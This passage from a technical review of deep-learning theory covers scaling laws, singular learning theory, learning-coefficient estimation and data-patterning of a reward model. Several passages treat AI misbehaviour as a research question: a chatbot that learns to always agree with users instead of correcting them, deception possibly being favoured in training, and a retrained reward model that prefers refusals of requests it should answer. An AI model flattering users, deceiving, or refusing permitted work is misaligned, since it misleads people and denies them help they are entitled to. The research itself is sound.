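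Cagnetta and colleagues used trained networks to measure γ, so the prediction isn't made entirely in advance. Several kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context it has enough data for. Their tests supported this, but only for contexts of a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those of current language models.

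Liu and Gore propose a very different theory, in which the exponents hardly depend on the data:

L = L₀ + c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/width + c₃/depth.

Here t is training time, weighted by the learning rate. They trace the exponent of 1/3 to the softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, because its gradients weaken as predictions become more confident. The width term comes from fitting more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The depth term comes from layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. Different data would change only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃. When each token appears only once, training time grows with the amount of data, so the exponent for data is also about 1/3.

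The two theories imply that very different amounts of data are needed to halve the reducible loss. The table compares them with two estimates for Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022.

| Source of the exponent | α for data | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia | 0.141 | 136 times as much |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
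| Chinchilla, original estimate | 0.28 | 12 times as much |
| Liu and Gore | 0.333 | 8 times as much |
| Chinchilla, later estimate | 0.37 | 6.5 times as much |

Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. The lower exponents fit early training, when a network still spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and the higher one fits later training. Their formula fits three families of language models well. When they let the exponent for time vary in four models from one family, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for width and depth is weaker because the models cover a limited range of sizes. Liu and Gore call for more work to verify the hypothesis.

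The main disagreement is over whether changing the data changes the exponent. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the rigorous theory, reports that measured exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the details of the network, which counts against Liu and Gore. But the two exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predict differ by only 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028, so they are weak evidence on this point. A better test would be to train the same network for a long time on texts with very different values of β and γ.

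*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, October 2026) derives an exact law for how loss falls with width in a toy language model that predicts each token from the one before. The loss depends on how unevenly word frequencies are distributed, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. This again connects scaling to the data, but because the model uses only one previous token, the result reveals little about the long contexts in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory. According to the review, rigorous results have only recently reached shallow networks that learn features, so exact theories of scaling are still far from covering large language models.

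### What a low loss leaves open

For alignment, the most immediate use of these results is to make experiments on small models more informative about large ones. If a large model trains very differently from a small one because its learning rate is wrong for its width, tests on the small model are a poor guide to the large one. µP and fitted formulas reduce that problem, and scaling laws let developers estimate a large model's loss before training it. But an accurate loss forecast doesn't show that a safety test will give the same result on both models.

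The order of learning may also matter. Suppose raters usually reward a chatbot for agreeing with users, because the users are usually right, and only occasionally reward it for correcting them. If the chatbot learned as a linear network does, it would learn to agree first, and training might stop before it learned when to correct them. Nobody can yet check this by calculation, because that would require finding the modes for agreement and correction in a real chatbot and measuring their strengths.

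LawrenceC's objection that learning mechanics doesn't identify a network's algorithm applies to all of these quantities, and Simon and colleagues leave the study of a network's goals to the "psychology" of models. One network could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, while another learned to add digit by digit and carry. Both could have zero loss on those sums, but only the second could add larger numbers correctly. The two networks might differ in sharpness, but Cohen and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that sharpness is connected to how well a network generalizes. Singular learning theory compares such solutions by their free energy, another quantity from statistical mechanics.

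## Singular learning theory: the theorem and its meaning

Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades developing singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning. Its central result is a theorem about free energy with stated assumptions, which is what people looking for exact definitions want. But the people who apply SLT to neural networks mostly use it as physicists would. As Jesse Hoogland described in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, they treat gradient descent as if it were an idealized Bayesian learner, work out what follows, and test the predictions on networks trained in the usual way.

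A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the parameters, which SLT writes as w. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all the settings, and multiplies each setting's probability by the probability that this setting gave to the data. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior. If Lₙ(w) is the average loss on n examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, then

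posterior(w) ∝ exp(−nLₙ(w)) × prior(w).

### Why networks are singular

The simplest models in classical statistics are called regular. In a regular model, every setting of the parameters gives a different function, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from the best setting. Models without these properties, including neural networks, are called singular.

A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into the neuron by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The weight settings that give the same function therefore form at least a curve. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, note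 that in ordinary ReLU networks every setting that minimises the loss has at least one direction in which the loss has no curvature.

This also matters for alignment, as Watanabe (2024) points out in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*. In many classical models each parameter has a definite role, so a statistician can read the parameters to find out why the model gives a certain answer. In a singular model the parameters don't have fixed roles, and reading them doesn't reveal whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

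### Counting the settings that do almost as well

Curvature is a poor way to describe a valley with a flat floor, so SLT measures volume. Let K(w) be the excess loss, the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds its minimum. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior on settings with an excess loss of at most ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number called the multiplicity, makes a smaller difference. A lower λ means that more settings do almost as well as the best one.

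In small cases, λ can be calculated by hand. Suppose each parameter is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If K = w², the excess loss is within ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so the share is ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, the share is ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. For an ordinary bowl with two parameters, K = w₁² + w₂², the good settings fill a disc of area πε, so the share is proportional to ε and λ = 1.

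A linear network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained to output zero, has the loss K = w₁²w₂². The loss is zero when either weight is zero, so the zero-loss settings form a cross along the two axes. The share of settings with loss below ε is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Excess loss | λ | m | Share within 0.0001 | Share within 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
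| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so Murfet and colleagues treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters, though it needn't be a whole number. λ is different from sharpness. Replacing w² with 100w² makes the valley ten times narrower at every ε but leaves the exponent λ at 1/2.

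Adding losses that depend on separate sets of parameters adds their λs, while multiplying them gives a loss with the smallest of their λs. For other losses, mathematicians look for new coordinates in which K is a product of even powers, such as u^(2k). If the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by |u|^h, then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) across the coordinates. For the ordinary bowl, setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²) and multiplies volumes by |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, but *Dead Directions* (2026) notes that computing them is impractical for typical networks.

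### The free energy formula

The free energy Fₙ is the negative logarithm of the total weight in the posterior before rescaling:

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) prior(w) dw.

A low free energy means that the model, averaged over its prior, gave the data a high probability. Watanabe proved that for large n

Fₙ = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded,

where L is the loss of the best setting on the n examples.

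Excess loss K reduces a setting's weight by a factor of about exp(−nK), so settings contribute little once K is well above 1/n. The share that remains is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ), and each setting in it has a weight of about exp(−nL). The negative logarithm of their product gives the two main terms, nL + λ log n. The first measures how badly the best setting fits, and the second penalises complexity.

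In a regular model the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard test for choosing between models. That test would almost never favour a network with a million parameters, which would have a penalty of 500,000 log n. Murfet and colleagues reply that the test is valid only for regular models, and that a network's λ may be far below d/2. λ also governs performance on new data. If the model can represent the truth exactly, a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss is about λ/n.

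The proof assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded region, that the random variation in the loss is small where the excess loss is small, and that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks don't meet the last condition, because a ReLU has a kink at zero.

### A crossover between two solutions

The formula also applies to separate regions of the parameter space, and the difference between two regions' free energies gives the posterior odds between them. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and an excess loss of 0.01, while an exact solution has no excess loss and λ = 50. Without the smaller terms, and measuring loss from the exact solution's, their free energies are

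F(simple) = 0.01n + 5 log n and F(exact) = 50 log n.

They are equal when n = 4,500 log n, which happens at about 48,600 examples.

| Examples | F(simple) | F(exact) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 146.1 | 460.5 | overwhelmingly for the simple solution |
| 48,000 | 533.9 | 538.9 | about 160 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 49,000 | 544.0 | 540.0 | about 56 to 1 for the exact solution |
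| 100,000 | 1,057.6 | 575.6 | overwhelmingly for the exact solution |

About 2% more data is enough to reverse the odds. Physicists call this kind of change a first-order phase transition. Liquid water and steam have equal free energies at the boiling point, so a slight change in temperature determines which is stable. Similarly, at 48,600 examples nearly all the posterior probability moves from one solution to the other, though neither solution changes much. The omitted terms could shift this crossover, by about 1,100 examples if they favoured one solution by 10.

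Watanabe notes that the solution with the lower free energy does not always predict better. Here the expected excess loss on new data is 0.01 + 5/n for the simple solution and 50/n for the exact one. The exact solution predicts better from 4,500 examples onwards, but a Bayesian learner stays with the simple one until it has more than ten times that many. Watanabe adds that such jumps from one solution to another make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

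*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this to alignment. Suppose the exact solution is a chatbot that corrects users when they are wrong, and the simple one always agrees with them. Even if every training example is right, the chatbot that always agrees could have nearly all the posterior probability until the data set is large enough. If developers included more examples of mistaken users, so that always agreeing raised the loss by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the crossover would fall to about 22,600 examples. But if always agreeing did not raise the training loss, more data would only increase the odds in its favour. The theorem ranks solutions by loss and λ, neither of which depends on the behaviour the developers intended.

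### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The λ/n formula for expected excess loss on new data applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, but developers end up with a single setting of the parameters. For the best-fitting setting, the expected excess loss is C/n. According to Murfet and colleagues, C equals λ in a regular model but is generally larger in a singular one.

The two kinds of learning are mathematically linked. Adding suitable random noise to gradient descent turns it into a method for sampling from a posterior, known as Langevin dynamics. The random batches of ordinary training already supply some noise. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), this noise would be enough for this sampling if the steps were small, the batches were much smaller than the data set, and the noise changed only slowly from one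 setting to another. The posterior is then "tempered", with a temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. When each batch is the whole data set, the temperature is zero and gradient descent only goes downhill.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies what noise does after the loss has reached zero. One example is the loss x₁⁴x₂², which is zero on both axes, with λ equal to 1/2 along the x₁-axis and 1/4 along the x₂-axis. Once training reaches a point on the x₁-axis, noise keeps pushing the parameters slightly off the axis, and the gradient brings them back. The valley around the x₁-axis gets wider towards the x₂-axis, so the average effect is a drift of −2/x₁, which becomes stronger as x₁ shrinks. When the parameters reach the x₂-axis, where λ is lower, they stay there.

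Larsson derives similar behaviour for any analytic loss, which suggests that noisy training could favour a low λ even without computing a posterior. But the result assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, very small steps and a fixed data set, and Larsson has not proved that the training process converges to the limit described. The analysis also starts where the loss is already zero. Earlier in training, a network may spend long periods near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions. There the volume of settings whose loss is at most ε above the current loss doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so the usual definition of λ fails. Levine lists finding the right replacement as an open problem.

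### Skalse's criticism

In November 2023 the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and do well on new ones, but Skalse would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to do badly. One reader replied that adding higher-degree terms often improves such fits. Classical theory already explains generalization with unlimited data, but with so little data, the result depends on the prior and on which functions the parameter settings produce. SLT's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so they can't explain what is special about neural networks.

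Skalse's example was a learner with 15 parameters for polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The training data consist of one point, (1, 1). According to Skalse, x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler functions through that point, so the learner is biased towards complexity. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, was not sure about this ranking, and Watanabe's rules suggest a tie. If the data cover at least five different inputs, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. A tie would still support Skalse's general point, because x⁴ would have the same λ as the constant function f(x) = 1, which most people would call simpler.

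Murfet granted the general point. λ measures how much information it takes to specify a function more and more precisely within a particular model, and an intuitively simple function could require a lot of information in some models. Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, and SLT comes close to answering it, apart from the gaps concerning finite data and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, which Murfet said the existing results were far from explaining. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to SLT had given readers a different impression, and thought the theory's present value lay in helping researchers understand phase transitions and the structures that emerge in training.

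Skalse agreed that SLT might help with those, and thought that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but this is an extra assumption that the theorems don't supply. Another participant gave a reason to believe it. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the joint between them can slide without changing the function, so a simpler line leaves the parameters more freedom. The polynomial learner has the same symmetries at every parameter setting, which may make it a poor guide to networks. Skalse replied that this depends on how a model's parameters produce its functions, and thinks theorists should study that directly.

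### Exact zeros and finite data

Dmitry Vaintrob, who defended physics-style theory against LawrenceC, accepts the Bayesian picture but questions the limit the theorem uses. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he points out that the theorem keeps the number of parameters fixed while the amount of data goes to infinity. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee the formula grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The formula can also depend on some quantity being exactly zero.

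A one-parameter case shows the difficulty. Suppose a two-layer linear network has the same weight w in both layers and has to learn a mode of strength s, so that K = (w² − s)². If s is exactly zero, K = w⁴ and λ = 1/4. If s is 0.01, the best settings are w = 0.1 and w = −0.1, K is roughly quadratic near each, and λ = 1/2. The theorem gives 1/2 for any nonzero s, however small. But w = 0 has an excess loss of only s², or 0.0001, and the data can't rule it out until n is well above 1/s², or 10,000. With less data than that, the free energy grows roughly as if λ were 1/4. If s were 0.0001, the change would come at around 100 million examples.

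Vaintrob applies this to a method that approximates a network's weight matrix by the product of two smaller ones. The learning problem is the same as in a deep linear network, and the matrix's singular values are the strengths of the modes. SLT's formula depends on how many singular values are exactly zero. In real networks, most of them roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.5 and the largest value is 1, the 100th is 0.1 and the 101st is 0.0995. There is no gap after which the rest could be treated as zero, and no amount of data is plenty for the 100th but far too little for the 101st. Vaintrob reports that when the small values are set to zero anyway, the formula doesn't even give the right rate at which free energy grows with n.

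An exact Bayesian formula exists for deep linear networks, so this would be a failure of the singular approximation, not of Bayesian learning as a model. However, Vaintrob only sketched the calculation, which treats one weight matrix separately from the rest of the network. The other example is networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, predicted their Bayesian behaviour, and experiments matched the prediction. The theory gives an irrational coefficient in place of λ, which is always rational.

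Vaintrob compares SLT to the harmonic oscillator, the simple model behind the textbook pendulum formula. That formula is exact in the limit of small swings and instructive well beyond it. Physicists can calculate its error at 45°, but nobody has a similar estimate for SLT's free energy formula in a large network. Wang and Yang (2026) make a start in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, which gives upper bounds on a Bayesian learner's expected loss that depend on λ and hold for finite data. However, these bounds don't show when one solution will replace another.

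In the discussion with Skalse, Murfet called the usefulness of the infinite-data limit "an empirical question, not something that is settled at the blackboard". The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with fairly little data in the small networks studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), but Murfet considered it an open question whether it would be as useful for large language models.

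## Singular learning theory measured in trained networks

Calculating λ exactly is impractical for an ordinary neural network, so testing SLT on one requires estimating it. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced the standard method in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). They define λ separately for each solution w*, counting only nearby parameter settings, and call this version the local learning coefficient.

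### How the estimate works

The method relies on a link between volume and average loss. If the share of settings with an excess loss K below ε is proportional to ε^λ, and each setting gets a weight of exp(−aK) for some positive number a, the average excess loss is

∫ K · K^(λ−1) exp(−aK) dK ÷ ∫ K^(λ−1) exp(−aK) dK = λ/a.

Multiplying the average of K by *a* therefore recovers λ. For example, when K = w², the average is 1/(2*a*), so λ = 1/2. When K = w⁴, it is 1/(4*a*), so λ = 1/4.

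Lau and colleagues set a to n/log n, where n is the number of examples. With a million examples, a is about 72,000. If the average loss of the nearby settings is 0.001 higher than the solution's, the estimate of λ is about 72.

To find nearby settings, a computer starts at the trained solution w* and takes thousands of small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on a random batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

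Researchers have to choose the step size, the strength γ of the pull, the number of steps, and how many early steps to discard. The step size matters most. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't get far enough from w* and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow.

The pull also affects the answer. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ should add 1/2 to λ, but it adds only

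½ × aμ/(aμ + γ).

When a is 72,000 and μ is 0.001, the contribution is 0.49 for γ = 1 and 0.21 for γ = 100. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for linear networks and γ = 100 for a small language model.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can check estimates of λ on deep linear networks, because Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for the λ of these networks. Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and their estimates agreed closely with the formula. But they had to tune the sampler for each size, using steps 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest. The formula also gives the lowest λ of any perfect solution, which may not be the λ of the solution they measured.

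The usual proofs that such samplers work don't cover these networks, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*. The proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, but with two or more layers it grows faster. Suppose the loss is proportional to w⁴ and each step subtracts 0.01w³ from w. A sampler at w = 10 moves to 0, but one at w = 15 overshoots to −18.75, then to about 47, then to about −1,000. A single burst of noise can therefore make the sampler diverge.

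Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on solutions they had constructed so that λ was known exactly. In networks with 10 million parameters, plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes that also made many of its runs diverge. Plain SGLD underestimated λ at the solutions where λ was lowest, though it was accurate at more typical ones. The best sampler was RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step for each parameter to the size of its recent gradients. On a real language model, it failed visibly when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. For networks whose true λ is unknown, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates made under the same conditions rather than relying on their absolute values.

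### Predictions and patterns in small networks

Lau and colleagues made such comparisons for ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to a lower λ and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. SLT suggests that higher learning rates and smaller batches should lower λ, because both raise the posterior's temperature and so make λ count for more relative to loss.

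Their more specific prediction was that Entropy-SGD, a training algorithm that tries to minimise the free energy around the current parameters, would find solutions with a lower λ than ordinary training does. It did so on a network that recognises handwritten digits. λ was about 1,000 for both algorithms, whereas a regular model with the same 1.9 million parameters would have a λ of about 930,000.

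In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues also tested a prediction in a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to represent more features than it has hidden neurons. With two hidden neurons, each solution looks like a set of arrows in a plane, and many solutions form regular polygons. SLT predicts that as a Bayesian learner gets more data, it will move from polygons with higher loss and lower λ to polygons with lower loss and higher λ. Chen and colleagues found evidence of such moves, and ordinary training went in the same direction. Lau and colleagues report that the loss fell in steps while λ rose in steps. The rise in λ is more informative than the steps in the loss, which are weak evidence by themselves because Saxe and colleagues' formula for deep linear networks also produces them without using λ.

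Hoogland and colleagues (2024) then studied a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training and divided the run into stages at the points where the estimates levelled off. The stages matched changes in the model's abilities. It first learned which word tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and later how to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the same text. SLT had not predicted which abilities would appear or when, so the researchers explained the pattern afterwards.

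George Wang and colleagues (2024) then estimated λ for one attention head at a time, where an attention head is a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones. They did this by letting the sampler move only that head's parameters. Heads with different functions developed differently, and the estimates helped the researchers find a previously unknown circuit for patterns of several words. λ was useful here as a measuring tool, although again nobody had predicted the result.

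The link with compression has a clearer theoretical basis. Lau and colleagues show that halving an already small error takes about λ extra bits of precision in the parameters. A network with a λ of 1,000 would need about 10,000 more bits to make the error 1,000 times smaller. Networks with a low λ should therefore tolerate more rounding of their parameters. Einar Urdshals and colleagues tested this on public language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that estimates of λ correlated closely with how far they could compress a model. But rounding also does more damage where the loss curves steeply, so an ordinary measure of curvature might have predicted compressibility about as well.

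Many of these researchers worked at Timaeus, an organization that applies SLT to AI safety. Timaeus wrote in a review of 2024 that its papers "verify key predictions" of SLT. That description fits the toy model better than it fits the experiments on training stages and attention heads.

### An outside test on a billion parameters

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a stricter test. They asked whether the network components that contribute most to a task are also the ones whose parameters have the least freedom. They used Pythia-1B, which has 144 components (attention heads and larger blocks called MLPs) and 154 saved training checkpoints. The task was to supply the right closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )".

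Ji and colleagues first identified 26 components involved in the task by switching off or altering parts of the network, without using λ. When they removed the information these components carried about which brackets were still open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information left accuracy at about 60%.

They then ranked all 144 components of the finished model by λ and by how much switching each one off changed the predictions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text.

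Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the sampled weights were no longer meaningfully near the trained solution. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the loss no longer affected the sampling. They therefore restricted their samples to a region where the predictions stayed almost the same.

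Within that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. In a typical measurement, everything beyond curvature changed the estimate by only 0.03%. The estimate was in effect a count of the steep directions, which David MacKay's 1992 formula for the effective number of parameters already provided. This is consistent with SLT, in which flat directions also contribute zero. But the measurements showed almost no sign of valleys shaped like w⁴, which SLT can describe without relying on ordinary curvature, where that method fails.

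The count also kept rising as Ji and colleagues increased a, because the curvatures had no gap between large and small and more directions counted as steep. Increasing a a hundredfold multiplied the count by about 16. This resembles Vaintrob's objection about singular values that follow a power law. A real λ would be the same for every sufficiently large a, but this count depended on the value the researchers chose.

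During training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in its importance. The correlation was almost as high, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own importance with that of a typical component, so curvature mostly followed a model-wide trend. The count of steep directions was more specific to each component, but for the 26 bracket components its changes correlated at only 0.09 with changes in importance. On this evidence, neither measure would reliably signal that a particular ability was forming.

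The estimates from the sampler that strayed followed the model's growing ability to track the distance to the last unmatched bracket, which the local measures missed. The earlier experiments on stages and heads may therefore have detected real changes using a quantity that was not quite λ. Ji and colleagues studied one model and one artificial task, so it is unclear how far this applies to other models and tasks.

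### Susceptibilities

The samples near a trained solution have another use. A susceptibility measures how a property of the network would respond to a small change in its training data. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a magnetic field. Let φ be the property, such as the loss on a benchmark, ℓ the loss on one training example, and L the average loss on all the training data. The susceptibility is

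χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where the covariance is taken over the sampled settings.

Suppose the sampler finds two settings equally often, with the same average loss L. Setting A has a benchmark loss of 1.0 and a loss of 0.2 on the example, while setting B has 0.6 and 0.4. The covariance is 0.22 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.02, so χ is +0.02. Giving the example more weight would favour A, which fits it better, and so raise the benchmark loss. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) traces the formula to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem from physics, which relates a system's response to a small push to how it fluctuates when left alone. Researchers can therefore estimate the effects of thousands of changes to the data without retraining the network.

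*Structural Inference* (Baker et al., 2026) calculated how properties of individual components in a language model with three million parameters would respond to different kinds of text, such as computer code or legal documents. The pattern of responses separated the attention heads that continue repeated sequences from those that handle common phrases. Researchers already knew of this distinction, so recovering it is a reasonable check on the new method.

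*Patterning* (2026), by George Wang and Daniel Murfet, runs the calculation in reverse, starting from a desired change in the network and working out which change in the data should produce it. In one experiment, they trained a small model to decide whether brackets balance, a task that several algorithms could solve perfectly on the training data. Wang and Murfet could influence which algorithm the model learned by choosing the data according to the λ of each solution.

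### Correcting a reward model

The largest network on which anyone appears to have used these sampling methods is a reward model with nine billion parameters. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and use its scores to train chatbots. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to correct a common fault in such models, which is that they score long and heavily formatted answers too highly.

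The benchmark pairs a better answer with a worse one. The longer or more formatted answer is the better one in "Easy" comparisons and the worse one in "Hard" comparisons. The uncorrected model chose the better answer in 42.4% of Hard comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance.

Wang and colleagues calculated the susceptibility of the benchmark losses to each of 74,508 training pairs. They set a target of lower loss on Hard comparisons and higher loss on Easy ones, computed a weight for each pair, and retrained the model from scratch. For pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They also tried a more detailed target that treated chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question separately.

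| Accuracy (%) | Original data | Simple target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Whole benchmark | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Requests the model should answer, Easy | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| Second benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The simple target had a serious side effect. The retrained model often preferred a refusal when a chatbot should have answered the request. Wang and colleagues suspected that the method had given too little weight to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, partly because the preferred answers were long. Retraining with their weights set back to 1 largely confirmed the suspicion. The drop on requests that should be answered shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 percentage points, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

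The main result is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried several targets and strengths before choosing one of each, and they used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure success. Their second benchmark was not fully independent, because they consulted it when choosing. The formula holds for small changes in the data, but theirs were large, and they describe the success of these changes as an empirical finding that the theory doesn't guarantee. Another method, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, gained 13.2 points on Hard comparisons without retraining. Patterning gained 14.2 points, but calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips.

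However, developers can reuse the weights without any new sampling. Doing so raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 16.0 points in a two-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a different family.

### The case for alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their case for SLT on how developers currently align models. Developers write examples of good behaviour, collect people's ratings of answers, or generate examples from written principles. All these methods shape the data and rely on training to produce the intended model. But a low loss doesn't show which computation a network has learned, and ordinary tests may not show it either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore want a theory that relates the structure of the data to the model's internal structure and to its behaviour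 on inputs outside the training data.

According to SLT, even when the data are good, a Bayesian learner may prefer a simple solution that is slightly wrong, such as a chatbot that always agrees.

As Murfet acknowledged in reply to Skalse, a low λ means that a function is simple only relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that mixes two functions, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random table of answers. The table has a λ of 1/16 and f₁ has a λ of 1/2, so the model is biased towards the table, although people would call it far more complicated. Developers therefore can't assume that honesty has a low λ because it is easy to describe, or that deception has a high one.

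No published experiment appears to have tested this argument on a property that matters for safety. The reward model experiment comes closest, since a reward model's faults affect the chatbots that developers train with it. But Wang and colleagues changed the data to improve benchmark scores, and did not compare the λ of a right solution with that of a simpler, slightly wrong one. The bracket experiment involved competing solutions, but they fitted the training data equally well and had nothing to do with safety. LOGML's project proposal *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment* suggests studying whether changes in λ during safety training are related to how easily users can trick a model into breaking its rules, but doesn't report an answer.

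In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute founded an alignment research organization called Sequent. Irving later announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that its name had changed to Resolution. The launch post, published under the original name, argues that theory helps researchers choose which directions to automate, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". SLT has given this claim limited support so far. Watanabe proved the theorem about λ long ago, but researchers still don't know how well their samplers measure λ in a large network.

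A direct test would be feasible on a small scale. Researchers could collect conversations in which agreeing with the user is nearly always right, and construct one solution that always agrees and another that corrects mistakes. They could estimate the loss and λ of each, predict how much data it would take for the second to replace the first, and publish the prediction before training a model on the conversations. A failed prediction could mean that gradient descent doesn't behave like a Bayesian learner or that the estimates of λ were wrong, so it would help to start with a model small enough to calculate λ exactly.

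## Features and belief states: toy models taken to transformers

Theorists have at least twice taken an idea from a model small enough to understand completely and looked for it in trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One group started from a puzzling observation about neurons and never settled on a definition of what it was looking for. Another first defined exactly what information an ideal predictor needs, then searched a network for it.

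### Five features in two dimensions

Interpretability researchers would like each neuron to respond to one recognisable thing, but many appear to respond to several. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied one possible explanation. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input, such as a floppy ear or a mention of Martin Luther King. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, and it could do so by storing them as overlapping directions in the space of its internal activity, an arrangement known as superposition.

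Their toy model compresses a list of n features, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, Wx, and then tries to recover the original:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

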